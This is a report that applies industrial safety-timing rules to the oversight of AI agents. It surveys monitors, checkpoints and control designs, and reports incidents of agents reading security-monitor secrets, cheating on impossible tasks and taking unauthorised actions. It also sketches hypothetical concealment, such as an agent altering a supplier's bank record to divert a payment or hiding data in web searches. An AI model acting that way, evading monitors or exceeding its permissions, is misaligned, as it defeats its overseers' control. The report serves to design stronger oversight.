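| The harmful step comes at the very end of the session | 51 min |
| The session lasts 10 minutes | 61 min |
| The review takes no time at all | 141 min |
| Staff react as slowly as OpenAI's did on 19 July | 8 h 4 min |
| The session lasts a day | 24 h 51 min |

Day-long sessions are realistic. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that people inside the company often used one of its models for tasks that took hours or a whole day. In a day-long session, halving the review delay would save a company 15 minutes out of nearly 25 hours.

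The 30-minute figure is also approximate. Carlucci and colleagues describe the delay as "on the order of" 30 minutes, which suggests a typical value and not a guaranteed maximum. They count it from the end of an "interaction", which could mean a whole session or a single exchange within one. If the two-hour session consisted of ten 12-minute exchanges and the monitor reviewed each one separately, the total would fall to 12 + 30 + 20 + 1 = 63 minutes. They also treat the 30 minutes as the wait until a person looks at the case. If OpenAI meant the wait for the automatic monitor, the case may then spend more time in a queue for human review.

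In the example, the stop command takes effect 51 minutes after the session ends. It can still end programs the agent left running, keep the agent from starting another session, and give engineers a reason to hold back its code. It can prevent only later harm, and cannot recall an email the agent sent in the first minute.

An alert after 171 minutes would come in time for three of the six invented deadlines: those for the wrong figure in a private draft, the records with 30 days of backups, and the records that a billing program reads at 18:00. If the agent overwrote the billing records at noon, staff would have about three hours after the alert to hold back the bills. The alert would come too late for the email, the published secret key and the entry into another company's system.

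### What the companies have changed since July

Waiting for the session to end takes up the largest part of the total time, and a monitor that works during the session removes that wait. In July, OpenAI described such a monitor for models that work on long tasks. It tracks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

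The order of these two steps determines how long the agent can keep doing damage. Suppose the monitor needs 1 minute to recognise a harmful step, and the user is asleep and sees the alert 8 hours later. If the monitor pauses the session first, the agent has 1 minute to do more damage, and the user's absence only delays the work. If the monitor only sends an alert, the agent has 8 hours. But pausing is safe only if the task can be left unfinished, and the half-finished database migration could not be.

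OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, and it trained them to do better. Before that training, a limit the user set at the start was most likely to lapse in the longest sessions, where a review done after the session ended would also come latest.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for the company's latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI tested and strengthened its research environments and extended the coverage of its monitoring. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor sees, and a company can raise it to 100% without shortening the delay. In the two-hour example, full coverage would make the alert more certain, but it would still come after 150 minutes.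 The monitoring is also expensive, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for it instead of charging for it.

Anthropic made its changes after incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a security test. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training among the company's responses.

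An engineer could not enter "real-time" into the sum because it doesn't specify a duration. It could mean a check before each command or an alert a few minutes after one. Anthropic later warned that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and said that its pre-release audits had not revealed how badly the models could behave.

### Seconds after each step

Experiments with automatic checks suggest how short the delay could become. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that checks for problems after each step the agent takes. A developer writes rules in ordinary language and links each one to a tool. One rule applies whenever the agent runs code, and checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the system tells the agent to delete the copy and make sure no other sensitive file is exposed. The system then ends the task and writes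 a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5. They measured how long the system took to recognise an incident and how long the agent then took to contain and repair it.

| Agent | Check | Response | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 17 s |
| Controls a robot in a simulated home | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 31 s |
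| Operates a web browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 38 s |

The 171 minutes is about 600 times as long as the code agent's 17 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, because timing in these tests starts only when the step is complete and so leaves out the time the step takes. The figures are also probably averages.

Even 17 seconds was often too long to prevent harm. The system recognised 542 of the 567 incidents that the code agent caused, but the harm was irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories of code tasks, so Xiao and colleagues did not count repairs there. These categories include reading sensitive files, posting them online and deleting them. For these actions, the available time ended during the step, before the check began. The system could only prevent a repetition, and it usually wrote a rule that did so.

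The checks made harmless robot tasks take 44% longer and browser tasks 40% longer. They raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so many of those runs are weak evidence about normal use. This test did not include the code agent.

Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules knowing which kinds of incident the tests contained, which favoured the method. When a language model wrote the rules instead, the code agent recognised about 85% of incidents, the robot 96% and the browser agent 89%. The method also relies on the agent to judge its own steps, including those where it has just made a mistake. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the agent should state how confident it is and refer doubtful cases to a person.

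### When to interrupt

A check after the step comes too late for an irreversible action, so the monitor has to intervene earlier, when it may have only hints of danger. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose when to intervene. It uses 1,139 simulated runs that each lead to harm, with two turns marked in each run. The first is the earliest visible sign of danger, such as a label that marks certain files as critical. The second is the turn at which harm becomes irreversible, such as a command that deletes those files without confirmation. A monitor reads the run turn by turn and may halt it once. For the best score, it has to halt the run between these two turns, before the second, and name the right kind of risk.

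| Monitor | Right moment and right risk | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

In most of the remaining runs, the monitor presumably halted at an acceptable moment but named the wrong risk.

These monitors may seem overcautious, and they rarely interrupted too late, but the simulation pauses while the monitor runs. A monitor that takes a minute per turn therefore does as well as one that takes a second. An agent that kept working in the meantime could pass the second point before the monitor finished.

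The benchmark contains no harmless runs, so it can't measure how often a monitor would halt ordinary work. If GPT-4o halted ordinary sessions as often as it halted these runs before any sign of danger, and one session in 1,000 was dangerous, it would stop about 310 harmless sessions for every dangerous one.

Some premature halts happen because monitors react to particular words. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. Gemini 2.5 Pro then halted at an acceptable moment in 115 runs that it had previously interrupted too early. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each improved in only 25 to 27 runs. The tested models are well behind the best of autumn 2026, so newer monitors may do better.

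People may not agree on when to intervene, which would make it hard to measure such monitors against human judgement. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators independently reviewed the same recording of a Claude agent taking 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy program. They followed the same written instructions and noted, for each action, whether they would have told the agent to pause, think again or clarify what it was doing.

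The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.047. One pair agreed on three actions in the second half of the run, and another pair on three in the first third. At one action every 22 seconds, the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, the first actions the two pairs agreed on would be 12 minutes apart. The choice of supervisor could therefore change the detection time by more than the whole response time of a fast automatic check.

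The evidence is thin because it comes from three people annotating one recording. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so the run contained no disaster for the annotators to prevent. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions, which suggests that the task was hard to explain. Modgil has since corrected errors in the part of the paper about an automatic trigger, but they do not affect this result.

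Language models were no better at judging the same recording. The smallest one, GPT-5.4 mini, never asked for an intervention. A Claude model that judged the recording twice under identical conditions told the agent to think again 6 times in one trial and 13 in the other.

People agreed far more often in PASTABench, where human reviewers accepted 90.4% of the labels that language models had proposed. Their task was easier, because they were checking an answer and each run had been built around a definite point of harm. The difference still suggests that a company should word its instructions around actions that cannot be undone, since supervisors will probably agree more readily on which actions those are than on when an agent seems to be struggling. Truck makers also found it easier to agree when they replaced the "onset" of a hazard with a distance in metres.

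### One chance before an irreversible action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids the argument about timing by fixing the checkpoints in advance. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or final report that the task is done, a second model sees the run so far and the action the agent is about to take. This supervisor can allow the action or replace it with another. It may intervene only once per run, and it is not told whether the run will fail.

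To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restore the shop to its state just before it and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action in place of the intervention and compare the success rates. This separates the supervisor's contribution from the agent's chance of recovering by itself. Five supervisors each watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Four of them also diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, when they could see the complete run and knew it had failed.

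| Supervisor | Gain in success rate, live | Gain in success rate, afterwards | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 47.1 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 32.3 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 37.1 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 45.2 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they almost always noticed that something was wrong. Yet the best of them raised the success rate by less than half. A supervisor can act in time and still choose an action that doesn't solve the problem.

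GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when it had to judge live, the only statistically significant difference of the four. It tended to step in too soon. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as decisive. Four fifths of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the action it was about to take. The agent could then make the same mistake later, after the supervisor had used its only intervention. Real supervisors can usually intervene more than once, so the limit of one intervention penalizes stepping in early more than practice would.

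Other features of the test make it easier than real oversight. The agents made honest mistakes and did not try to hide them, and most of the runs failed. A company whose agents rarely fail would see many more false alarms for each failure prevented. The shop also has a short list of irreversible actions, but for an agent that can run any program, somebody would have to write that list.

With checkpoints, the agent waits for the supervisor's answer, so a slow supervisor makes the task take longer, but the money cannot leave while the supervisor is deciding. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced an average of 8,660 tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in, at each checkpoint. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that takes 87 seconds, so a run with the average 17 checkpoints would wait about 25 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 1,000 tokens at each checkpoint, so the same run would wait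 less than 3 minutes.

The two supervisors that wrote the most at each checkpoint also achieved the largest live gains, but five models are too few to show that longer thinking was the reason. In the diagnoses made afterwards, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis let it reason about twelve times as long, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained 4.5 points from a similar increase, which could be due to chance. Because the effect varied by model, a company would have to test its own supervisor before deciding how many of those 25 minutes it can save.

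## Faults with no clear beginning, and faults that conceal themselves

The agents in the simulated online shop made honest mistakes, and the experimenters had listed in advance which actions to check. In real use, an agent may have picked up a harmful habit in training, long before anyone sees it, or it may hide what it is doing. The rule that handling time must be shorter than available time works only if a fault has a clear start and a check can find it, and an AI agent's fault may meet neither condition.

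### Worn parts, wrong designs and deliberate acts

IEC 61508 sorts failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at a random time because hardware degrades. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes the start of both definitions. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate a systematic failure (*systematic failure*, in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, 2014).

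Suppose the controller of the invented reactor counts milliseconds in a 32-bit counter. The counter returns to zero after 49.7 days, and a programming error then keeps the quench valve shut. The error is present from installation but has no effect for seven weeks. A new controller with the same program would fail in the same way, and so would a backup controller started at the same moment as the first. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, quotes an ISO report, according to which a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 once certain conditions are met. SIL calculations leave such failures out for this reason, and Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* assigns them to management systems instead.

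The time limit best fits random hardware failures, in which a part works until some moment and then stops, and a periodic test can find the failure from then on. With the counter, time can be measured only from day 49.7, when the error first has an effect, and even then a test for broken parts would find nothing wrong. The IEC 61511 definition covers the counter from that day on because it does not depend on the cause of the failure. The definition fits badly when a person chooses the moment of failure and how fast the process then moves.

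All of these causes can affect the same sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts faults in a self-driving car's outward-facing sensors by root cause, and the first three rows of the table use its examples. The last row comes from ISO's list of causes of hazardous events.

| Cause | Example | When it begins | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part degrades | A light detector loses sensitivity | When the part degrades, perhaps slowly | ISO 26262 |
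| The design is wrong | The sensor's software puts data in the wrong order | At the design stage, with an effect only in certain conditions | ISO 26262 |
| The surroundings exceed what the sensor can do | Dirt collects on the radar's cover | When the conditions arise, although nothing has failed | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody attacks the system | An intruder exploits a security weakness | When the intruder chooses | ISO/SAE 21434 |

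Some faults belong in two rows. A cracked lens is a hardware fault, but moisture that condenses behind the crack may cause the harm.

Faults in a trained AI model are design faults, even though the model's behaviour can look random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software fails systematically, so counting random failures cannot measure its safety and does little to uncover the underlying design problems. The paper considers machine learning models even less suited to hardware techniques than other software, because they are larger, more complex and not deterministic.

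An agent that oversteps its limits in one run out of 1,000 differs from a valve with the same failure rate, because every copy of the model has the same tendency, while a worn valve in one plant does not make the valve in the next plant stick. The agent's rate also depends on its task. In OpenAI's tests in July, the agents most likely to look for a way to cheat were usually those with an impossible task, so a rate measured on solvable tasks would probably have been too low.

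### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers cars that are dangerous even when everything in them works as designed, because a function's specification or performance is inadequate. This includes functions that rely on AI algorithms. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. In one of ISO 21448's examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes, although the sensor, computer and brakes all work as designed. Uber's car in Tempe had the same kind of problem, since its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

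ISO calls the circumstance that brings out such a weakness a triggering condition. In the braking example, it is whatever makes that sign look like a vehicle. ISO adds in a note that several conditions can build up gradually. Low sun, a wet road and a dirty windscreen might each be harmless until all three are present, and the problem then has no single starting moment. For OpenAI's agents, an impossible task seems to have been a triggering condition.

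Harm can also require two weaknesses at once. ISO describes a highway assistant that sometimes steers along the wrong path and a camera that sometimes fails to detect an inattentive driver. Harm occurs only if the assistant takes the wrong path while the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect the inattention. The camera's weakness resembles a latent fault, except that no test for a broken camera would find it.

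Since a weakness of this kind is always present, engineers have to ask how often it leads to danger. Among ISO's examples of an acceptance criterion are a maximum number of incidents per hour and a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. The developers then need a test long enough to support the claim. If a test produces no hazardous behaviour at all, a standard statistical rule gives the length needed for 95% confidence:

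test length = 3 ÷ acceptable rate

Supporting a claim of less than one hazardous event per million kilometres therefore takes 3 million kilometres without one. Supporting a claim that an AI agent causes harm in no more than one session in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless sessions that resemble real use. Even then, the result does not show whether anyone could stop a harmful session in time.

Detection and reaction times still matter under ISO 21448. The driver or the automated system must respond when either detects a failure or a weakness of the function. One possible result is a minimal risk condition, which ISO describes as the counterpart of the safe state in ISO 26262. But the standard applies only to road vehicles, and it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A second edition was a working draft in July 2026, according to the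 Serbian institute's record for ISO.

### What IEC 61508 requires against malicious action

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the analysis finds a security threat reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends but does not require that engineers analyse the threats and then the system's vulnerabilities. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter that collects the standards' security clauses, finds none in part 2 of IEC 61508, which covers hardware, and concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to make a system secure. By contrast, IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment, a design that can withstand the risks found, and access controls on the interface that engineers use to change the safety function.

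The third edition of IEC 61508 also limits its security requirements to the hazard analysis, and IEC refers readers to its IEC 62443 security standards for the rest. An AI agent that exceeds its authority could count as "unauthorised action" whether or not it intends harm, so a hazard analysis ought to include it, but IEC 61508 would not specify how to handle it.

According to the chapter, an intruder can undermine a safety analysis in three ways, and each one also upsets a calculation about time.

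- The intruder can create the hazard, for example by letting more reactant into a reactor. The temperature may then rise faster than in any failure that the engineers considered, which shortens the available time.
- The intruder can make the hazard more frequent. If a temperature that was expected to rise once a year rises every day, the safety function changes from low-demand to high-demand mode. A single channel that relies on 100 tests per demand would need a test every 14.4 minutes.
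- The intruder can disable the safety function, for example by blocking the sensor's signal. Detection may then never happen.

### An attack that stays within the permitted limits

An intruder can use up the available time without breaking any rule. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, September 2026) looks for attacks on industrial control systems that are detected correctly but too late for the recovery procedure to work. The attacker is assumed to be able to change settings remotely, but only within the permitted limits, and to lose all access as soon as the alarm sounds. Software works out the limits from the plant's control program, alarm rules and recovery procedures, and learns from operating records how quickly the process moves. A language model suggests attacks, and a simulated controller runs them to test whether recovery succeeds.

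One attack overfills a tank in a water treatment plant. The tank holds 100 units and normally stands at 80. The controller starts to correct the level at 82, and the alarm sounds at 90. The attacker gradually increases the inflow and reduces the drainage, then opens the inlet fully and stops the drainage when the level passes 88. The controller checks for alarms in cycles, so the level has reached 96 by the time the recovery begins. The inlet valve needs about 3 seconds to close, and the level rises by about 1.5 units a second in the meantime:

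96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5

The remaining 4 units allowed 2.7 seconds, but the valve needed 3. In ordinary operation the same alarm and recovery worked, and the level peaked at about 95. With the same delays and an alarm at 89, the level would have stopped at 99.5.

Engineers could have found this in advance by treating the attacker's settings as one more operating condition. The available time is the minimum across all settings the limits permit, so engineers should calculate it with the inlet fully open and the drain shut, even if the operating records contain no example of that combination.

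Abbas and colleagues tested 517 attacks on three test plants. In 392 of them, or 76%, the plant was beyond recovery when the alarm came. In 222 of these, the recovery was too slow. In the other 170, the recovery itself would have caused a new danger. For example, opening a relief vent would send 18 kilograms of gas a second into a pipe built for 15. Earlier alarms, lower limits on the speed of changes and extra recovery steps reduced the total from 392 to 111. Adding one of two published attack detectors to the original plants helped less, because one detector raised the alarm in time in only 28% of the 392 cases and the other in only 20%. Abbas and colleagues warn that an alarm set too early would produce more false alarms.

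The 76% comes from software that searched for exactly these cases, so it does not estimate how often a real attack would succeed. Two other attack-generating programs without this aim produced such cases only 7% and 8% of the time. The test plants also lacked the independent safety system that a real plant often has. At a commercial fertiliser plant, Abbas and colleagues simulated an attack on a steam boiler. The recovery again came too late, but the boiler's own protection system shut the unit down. The plant would have lost production, but the protection would have prevented further damage. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their recovery guidance so that operators step in earlier.

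### Where the clock starts for a trained system

It is hard to say when a trained system goes wrong. Suppose a model learns in March to delete files it takes for clutter. A company starts using it in June but does not allow it to delete anything until September. At 10:02 on 20 October, the agent finds an archive that looks like clutter and deletes it. Counted from March, the available time would be seven months, and almost any monitor would be fast enough. That figure is useless because for most of those months nobody could have seen any sign of the fault in the logs.

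The problem goes away if the clock starts at the agent's first step towards the harmful effect. In the example, that step is the command at 10:02, and the available time is a second or two. Engineers can also measure the oversight this way, by having a script issue the forbidden command and timing the response. They cannot inject a habit into a model at a known moment, the way they can inject a sensor fault into a car.

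When several steps could count as the first, choosing one takes some judgement. In the attack on Hugging Face, measuring from the first access to the internet gave an interval of days instead of minutes, but not every attack would start that way. Another agent might already have legitimate internet access, and a monitor that watched only for an escape from the sandbox would miss its attack.

Security engineers make a similar choice for buildings. An intruder might need 2 minutes to get from the fence to the door, 5 to break through the door and 3 to open the safe, while the guards need 6 minutes to arrive. A sensor on the door leaves 8 minutes, which is enough, but a sensor on the safe leaves only 3, which is too few however reliable the sensor is. The company would ideally start counting at the last step that every route has to pass through and that still leaves time to react. If no such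 step exists, a monitor that reacts afterwards cannot protect against all the routes.

Some harm can't be traced to a distinct step. An agent that gives slightly biased advice for a year might never give an answer that a reviewer would reject by itself. There is then no moment from which to measure a time interval, and the company is left with the approach of ISO 21448, estimating how often the behaviour occurs and deciding whether that is acceptable.

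### Harm that has no natural speed

Chemistry determines how quickly the reactor heats up, and mechanics determine how quickly the car leaves its lane. The time between an agent's command and the loss depends on software, other people and what the agent tries next, and no comparable law determines it. An engineer can still set a lower limit on that time for each type of action by assuming that every step happens as fast as it could.

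Nuclear inspectors have long worked with limits of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, and a state can work as fast as it likes. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's glossary, in which the agency assumes that the state already has every secret facility it needs, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The agency estimates how long the state would then need to convert the material, and the detection time should roughly match that estimate.

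The assumptions are cautious, but the comparison would not satisfy a safety engineer, because if detection takes as long as the conversion, no time remains for a reaction. The glossary also accepts a longer detection time for states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material. A company might want to relax its limits in the same way for an agent with a good record, but that record would cover only the tasks the agent had done so far and that version of the model.

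For an AI agent, the equipment often sets the lower limit. Suppose an agent can reach a 2-gigabyte customer database over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second. Copying the whole database takes at least 16 seconds. Agents may usually take ten minutes, but the company should plan for 16 seconds, just as the designers of the water tank should have assumed a fully open inlet. If losing the first megabyte already counts as the hazardous event, the limit falls to 0.008 seconds, which is too short for any monitor that reacts after the copying starts.

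For actions like these, a deliberate delay can create the available time, so no one has to estimate it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about interrupting AI agents, suggests that the law could require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. It would limit the rule to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

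These limits hold only for the routes someone has thought of. A tank has a known number of pipes, but an agent that can run any program may send data by a route nobody has listed. A company that holds every outgoing email for 10 minutes still has no lower limit for data the agent hides in the text of a web search. The reply to this objection is therefore sound for agents with a short list of permitted actions but weak for agents with general access to a computer.

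### When the system avoids detection

Concealment is the most serious difficulty because safety engineers add up maximum times, and a system that hides its actions has no maximum detection time. Suppose an hourly review has a 50% chance of recognising a concealed action. If the reviews were independent, one action in 1,024 would still be undiscovered after ten hours, and the company could not be certain of discovery by any particular hour. But reviews of the same action are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that an agent has misled once will probably accept the same explanation again, so ten reviews may be little better than one.

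AI laboratories report that reading a model's written reasoning often reveals misbehaviour but is not fully reliable, because the reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. An agent may also interfere with the monitor. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets belonging to the company's security monitoring, which could have helped them interfere with it.

A check that takes place before an action has any effect does not depend on noticing a fault. If a payment cannot leave until a separate system has approved it, the agent gains nothing by hiding its intentions, however long it does so. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from European law. They consider review after the fact insufficient on its own for irreversible actions, such as emailing outsiders or changing a live database, if the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.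 In those cases they would require a way to intervene while the agent acts, such as a confirmation prompt.

This solves the timing problem, but the check must still recognise the harmful action. If it refuses 99% of harmful payments, one in 100 gets through however fast the check runs, just as a diagnostic test misses failures outside its coverage. An agent that conceals its purpose can raise the share that gets through.

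An agent might maintain a company's supplier records and pay its invoices. In March it changes a supplier's bank account number, which it has permission to do because suppliers do change banks. In June, when it goes to pay a genuine invoice for €40,000, a check compares the account number with the supplier's record, finds that they match, and approves the payment. The check runs on time and works as designed, but it relies on a record that the agent has changed. To catch this payment, the check would need an account number that the supplier had confirmed by telephone and that the company had stored where the agent could not change it.

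If the company discovers the payment in September, the time limit has long passed. Carlucci and colleagues would have a company in that position halt the system, audit everything it did while the oversight was inadequate, repair the harm, and change the design before the system runs again. In this example, the audit would have to go back at least to March, when the agent changed the account number, although the money did not leave until June.

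## What oversight would need in order to meet the time limit

An audit after a diverted payment can at best repair the harm. To prevent it, a company has to decide before the agent starts work which actions must wait for approval, which the agent may take while a monitor watches, and what will stop the agent if something goes wrong. Eight requirements follow from the rule that handling time must be shorter than available time:

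1. List every type of action the agent can take, with the shortest time in which it could become irreversible.
2. Check an action before the agent carries it out if that time is shorter than the handling time.
3. Lengthen the available time of other actions where the margin is thin, by delaying their effects, limiting their rate or keeping backups.
4. Stop the agent automatically wherever a person would respond too late.
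5. Define a safe state for each task, including what happens when a check gives no answer.
6. Add up guaranteed maximum times instead of typical ones.
7. Test the whole chain, from the harmful action to the safe state, with planted faults.
8. Repeat the analysis when the model, its permissions or the number of agents changes.

### Which actions have to wait

Nannini and colleagues list what common types of agent do. A customer service agent, for example, looks up orders, writes replies and processes refunds. A coding agent writes and tests code, adds it to a shared codebase and installs it on servers. The table shows the available times calculated for an invented coding agent.

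| Action | Shortest available time | What the company does | Available time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its own copy of the code | Days, until somebody uses the copy | Monitors the session | Unchanged |
| Adds code to the shared codebase | Minutes, until a program runs the code | Delays the change for an hour | 60 minutes |
| Overwrites records that have no backup | None | Makes a backup first and keeps it for 30 days | Up to 30 days |
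| Rents up to 2,000 servers at €5 an hour each | 6 minutes, until the bill reaches €1,000 | Allows at most 100 servers | 2 hours |
| Sends a file to an outside address | Seconds | Checks the file before it leaves | No deadline |

The last row has no deadline because the file stays where it is until the check is complete.

This solution depends on a check that can judge the action. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, casts doubt on whether anyone could identify every possible sequence of actions by a fully autonomous AI system. Without a way to judge a planned sequence, a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. If a company can neither judge an action in advance nor delay its effect, it has to withdraw the agent's permission to take that action or confine the agent to a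 place where the action does no harm, as in Adelard's example of a robot in an enclosed space.

An undo function lengthens the available time in the same way as a backup. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety with a companion report on managing agents, describes a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks". These would group an agent's actions so that staff could reverse them as a single unit. The company still has to subtract the time the reversal takes.

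Slowing the agent down can also gain time when a monitor detects a possible problem but can't confirm it. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that starts by limiting how often the agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. Suppose an agent has already paid out €500 in wrong refunds, the company can accept a loss of €1,000, and the agent pays out €20 a minute. The company has 25 minutes before it reaches that limit. If the monitor cuts the agent's speed to a tenth, the company has more than 4 hours, enough for an employee to investigate.

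### The 171-minute case with a delay

In the earlier example, a coding agent took a harmful step at the start of a two-hour session, and the stop came 171 minutes later. The company could redesign its oversight under these assumptions:

- Irreversible actions wait for a check. If the check gives no answer within a minute, the system refuses the action.
- Reversible actions go into a holding area and take effect after one hour.
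- A monitor reads the new log entries every 60 seconds and has 60 seconds to give its verdict. If the verdict is late, a simple program pauses the agent.
- When the monitor raises an alarm, the same program withdraws the agent's access and freezes the holding area within 5 seconds.

| Stage | Original oversight | Redesigned oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the session to end | 120 min | None |
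| Monitoring | 30 min | 120 s |
| A person judges the alert | 20 min | After the stop |
| Stopping the agent | 1 min | 5 s |
| Handling time | 171 min | 125 s |

The handling time of 125 seconds fits within the hour, and even within half of it, the margin that many plant engineers use. Session length no longer matters because the monitor runs while the agent works.

The 120 seconds are a guaranteed maximum only because a late verdict pauses the agent. A language model has no fixed upper limit on its response time, so the company has to impose one, as a watchdog timer does for messages on a network. The program that enforces the limit should be simple, and the agent must not be able to change it. Bengio and colleagues likewise recommend shutdown mechanisms that run with system privileges outside the agent's reasoning.

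Freezing the holding area is as important as stopping the agent, because otherwise the harmful change would still take effect at the end of the hour. An employee who takes 20 minutes to judge the alert finishes about 22 minutes after the harmful step. If nobody is available until morning, the changes stay frozen and the company loses a night's work.

The delay would be much less practical with the original monitoring, because it would have to exceed 171 minutes, or be 342 minutes to keep the same margin of half the delay. For a day-long session, that margin would require a delay of about 50 hours.

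The holding area also has to be private to one agent. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through files in a shared store, so a change could do harm before it takes effect if other agents can read it. As with diagnostic coverage, the 125 seconds apply only to harmful actions that the monitor recognises.

### Language models that advise on plant faults

Chemical engineers have begun to test language models in a job with physical deadlines, so far in simulation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. When a pump stops or a cooler weakens, a language model receives the measurements and alarms and proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump, reducing the feed or changing the target of an ordinary controller. Eleven independent safety functions act when the plant reaches fixed limits,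 and six of them also stop the plant. The model cannot change the limits or override these functions.

Under this arrangement, the model has to correct the fault before a safety function stops the plant, and the safety function has to act before the hazardous event. A late or wrong proposal therefore results in lost production, which Vyas and Mercangöz assume costs $20,000 per stop, but the protection against injury does not depend on the model.

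The time until the first plant stop varies greatly between faults.

| Fault | Time from fault to plant stop if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| The pump that returns liquid to the column stops | 6.9 min |
| The condenser loses most of its cooling | 13.2 min |
| The drum below the condenser leaks | 36.2 min |
| The feed pump stops | 71.1 min |
| A pressure sensor reads too low | 187.5 min |

Without a language model, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the tests that compared four models, the three larger ones reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8 when their proposals were checked. But Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the model and the check worked, so no proposal could arrive late.

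The published decision times show that some decisions would have come too late in a running plant. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to 2 minutes to confirm a failure of the pump in the first row. That leaves as little as 294 seconds for the decision and for the standby pump to take effect. The average decision took between 8 and 405 seconds, depending on the model and the check. Four of the 25 combinations averaged more than 294 seconds, and all four used a check that simulated the next 30 minutes of operation before accepting a proposal. A careful check can therefore use up the time available to respond, and the slowest decisions would have taken longer than these averages.

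A bad action can also shorten the available time. When the drum leaked, one model lowered the target for the drum's level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the fault instead of 36. A monitor that calculated its deadline when the fault occurred would have overestimated the available time by about 23 minutes.

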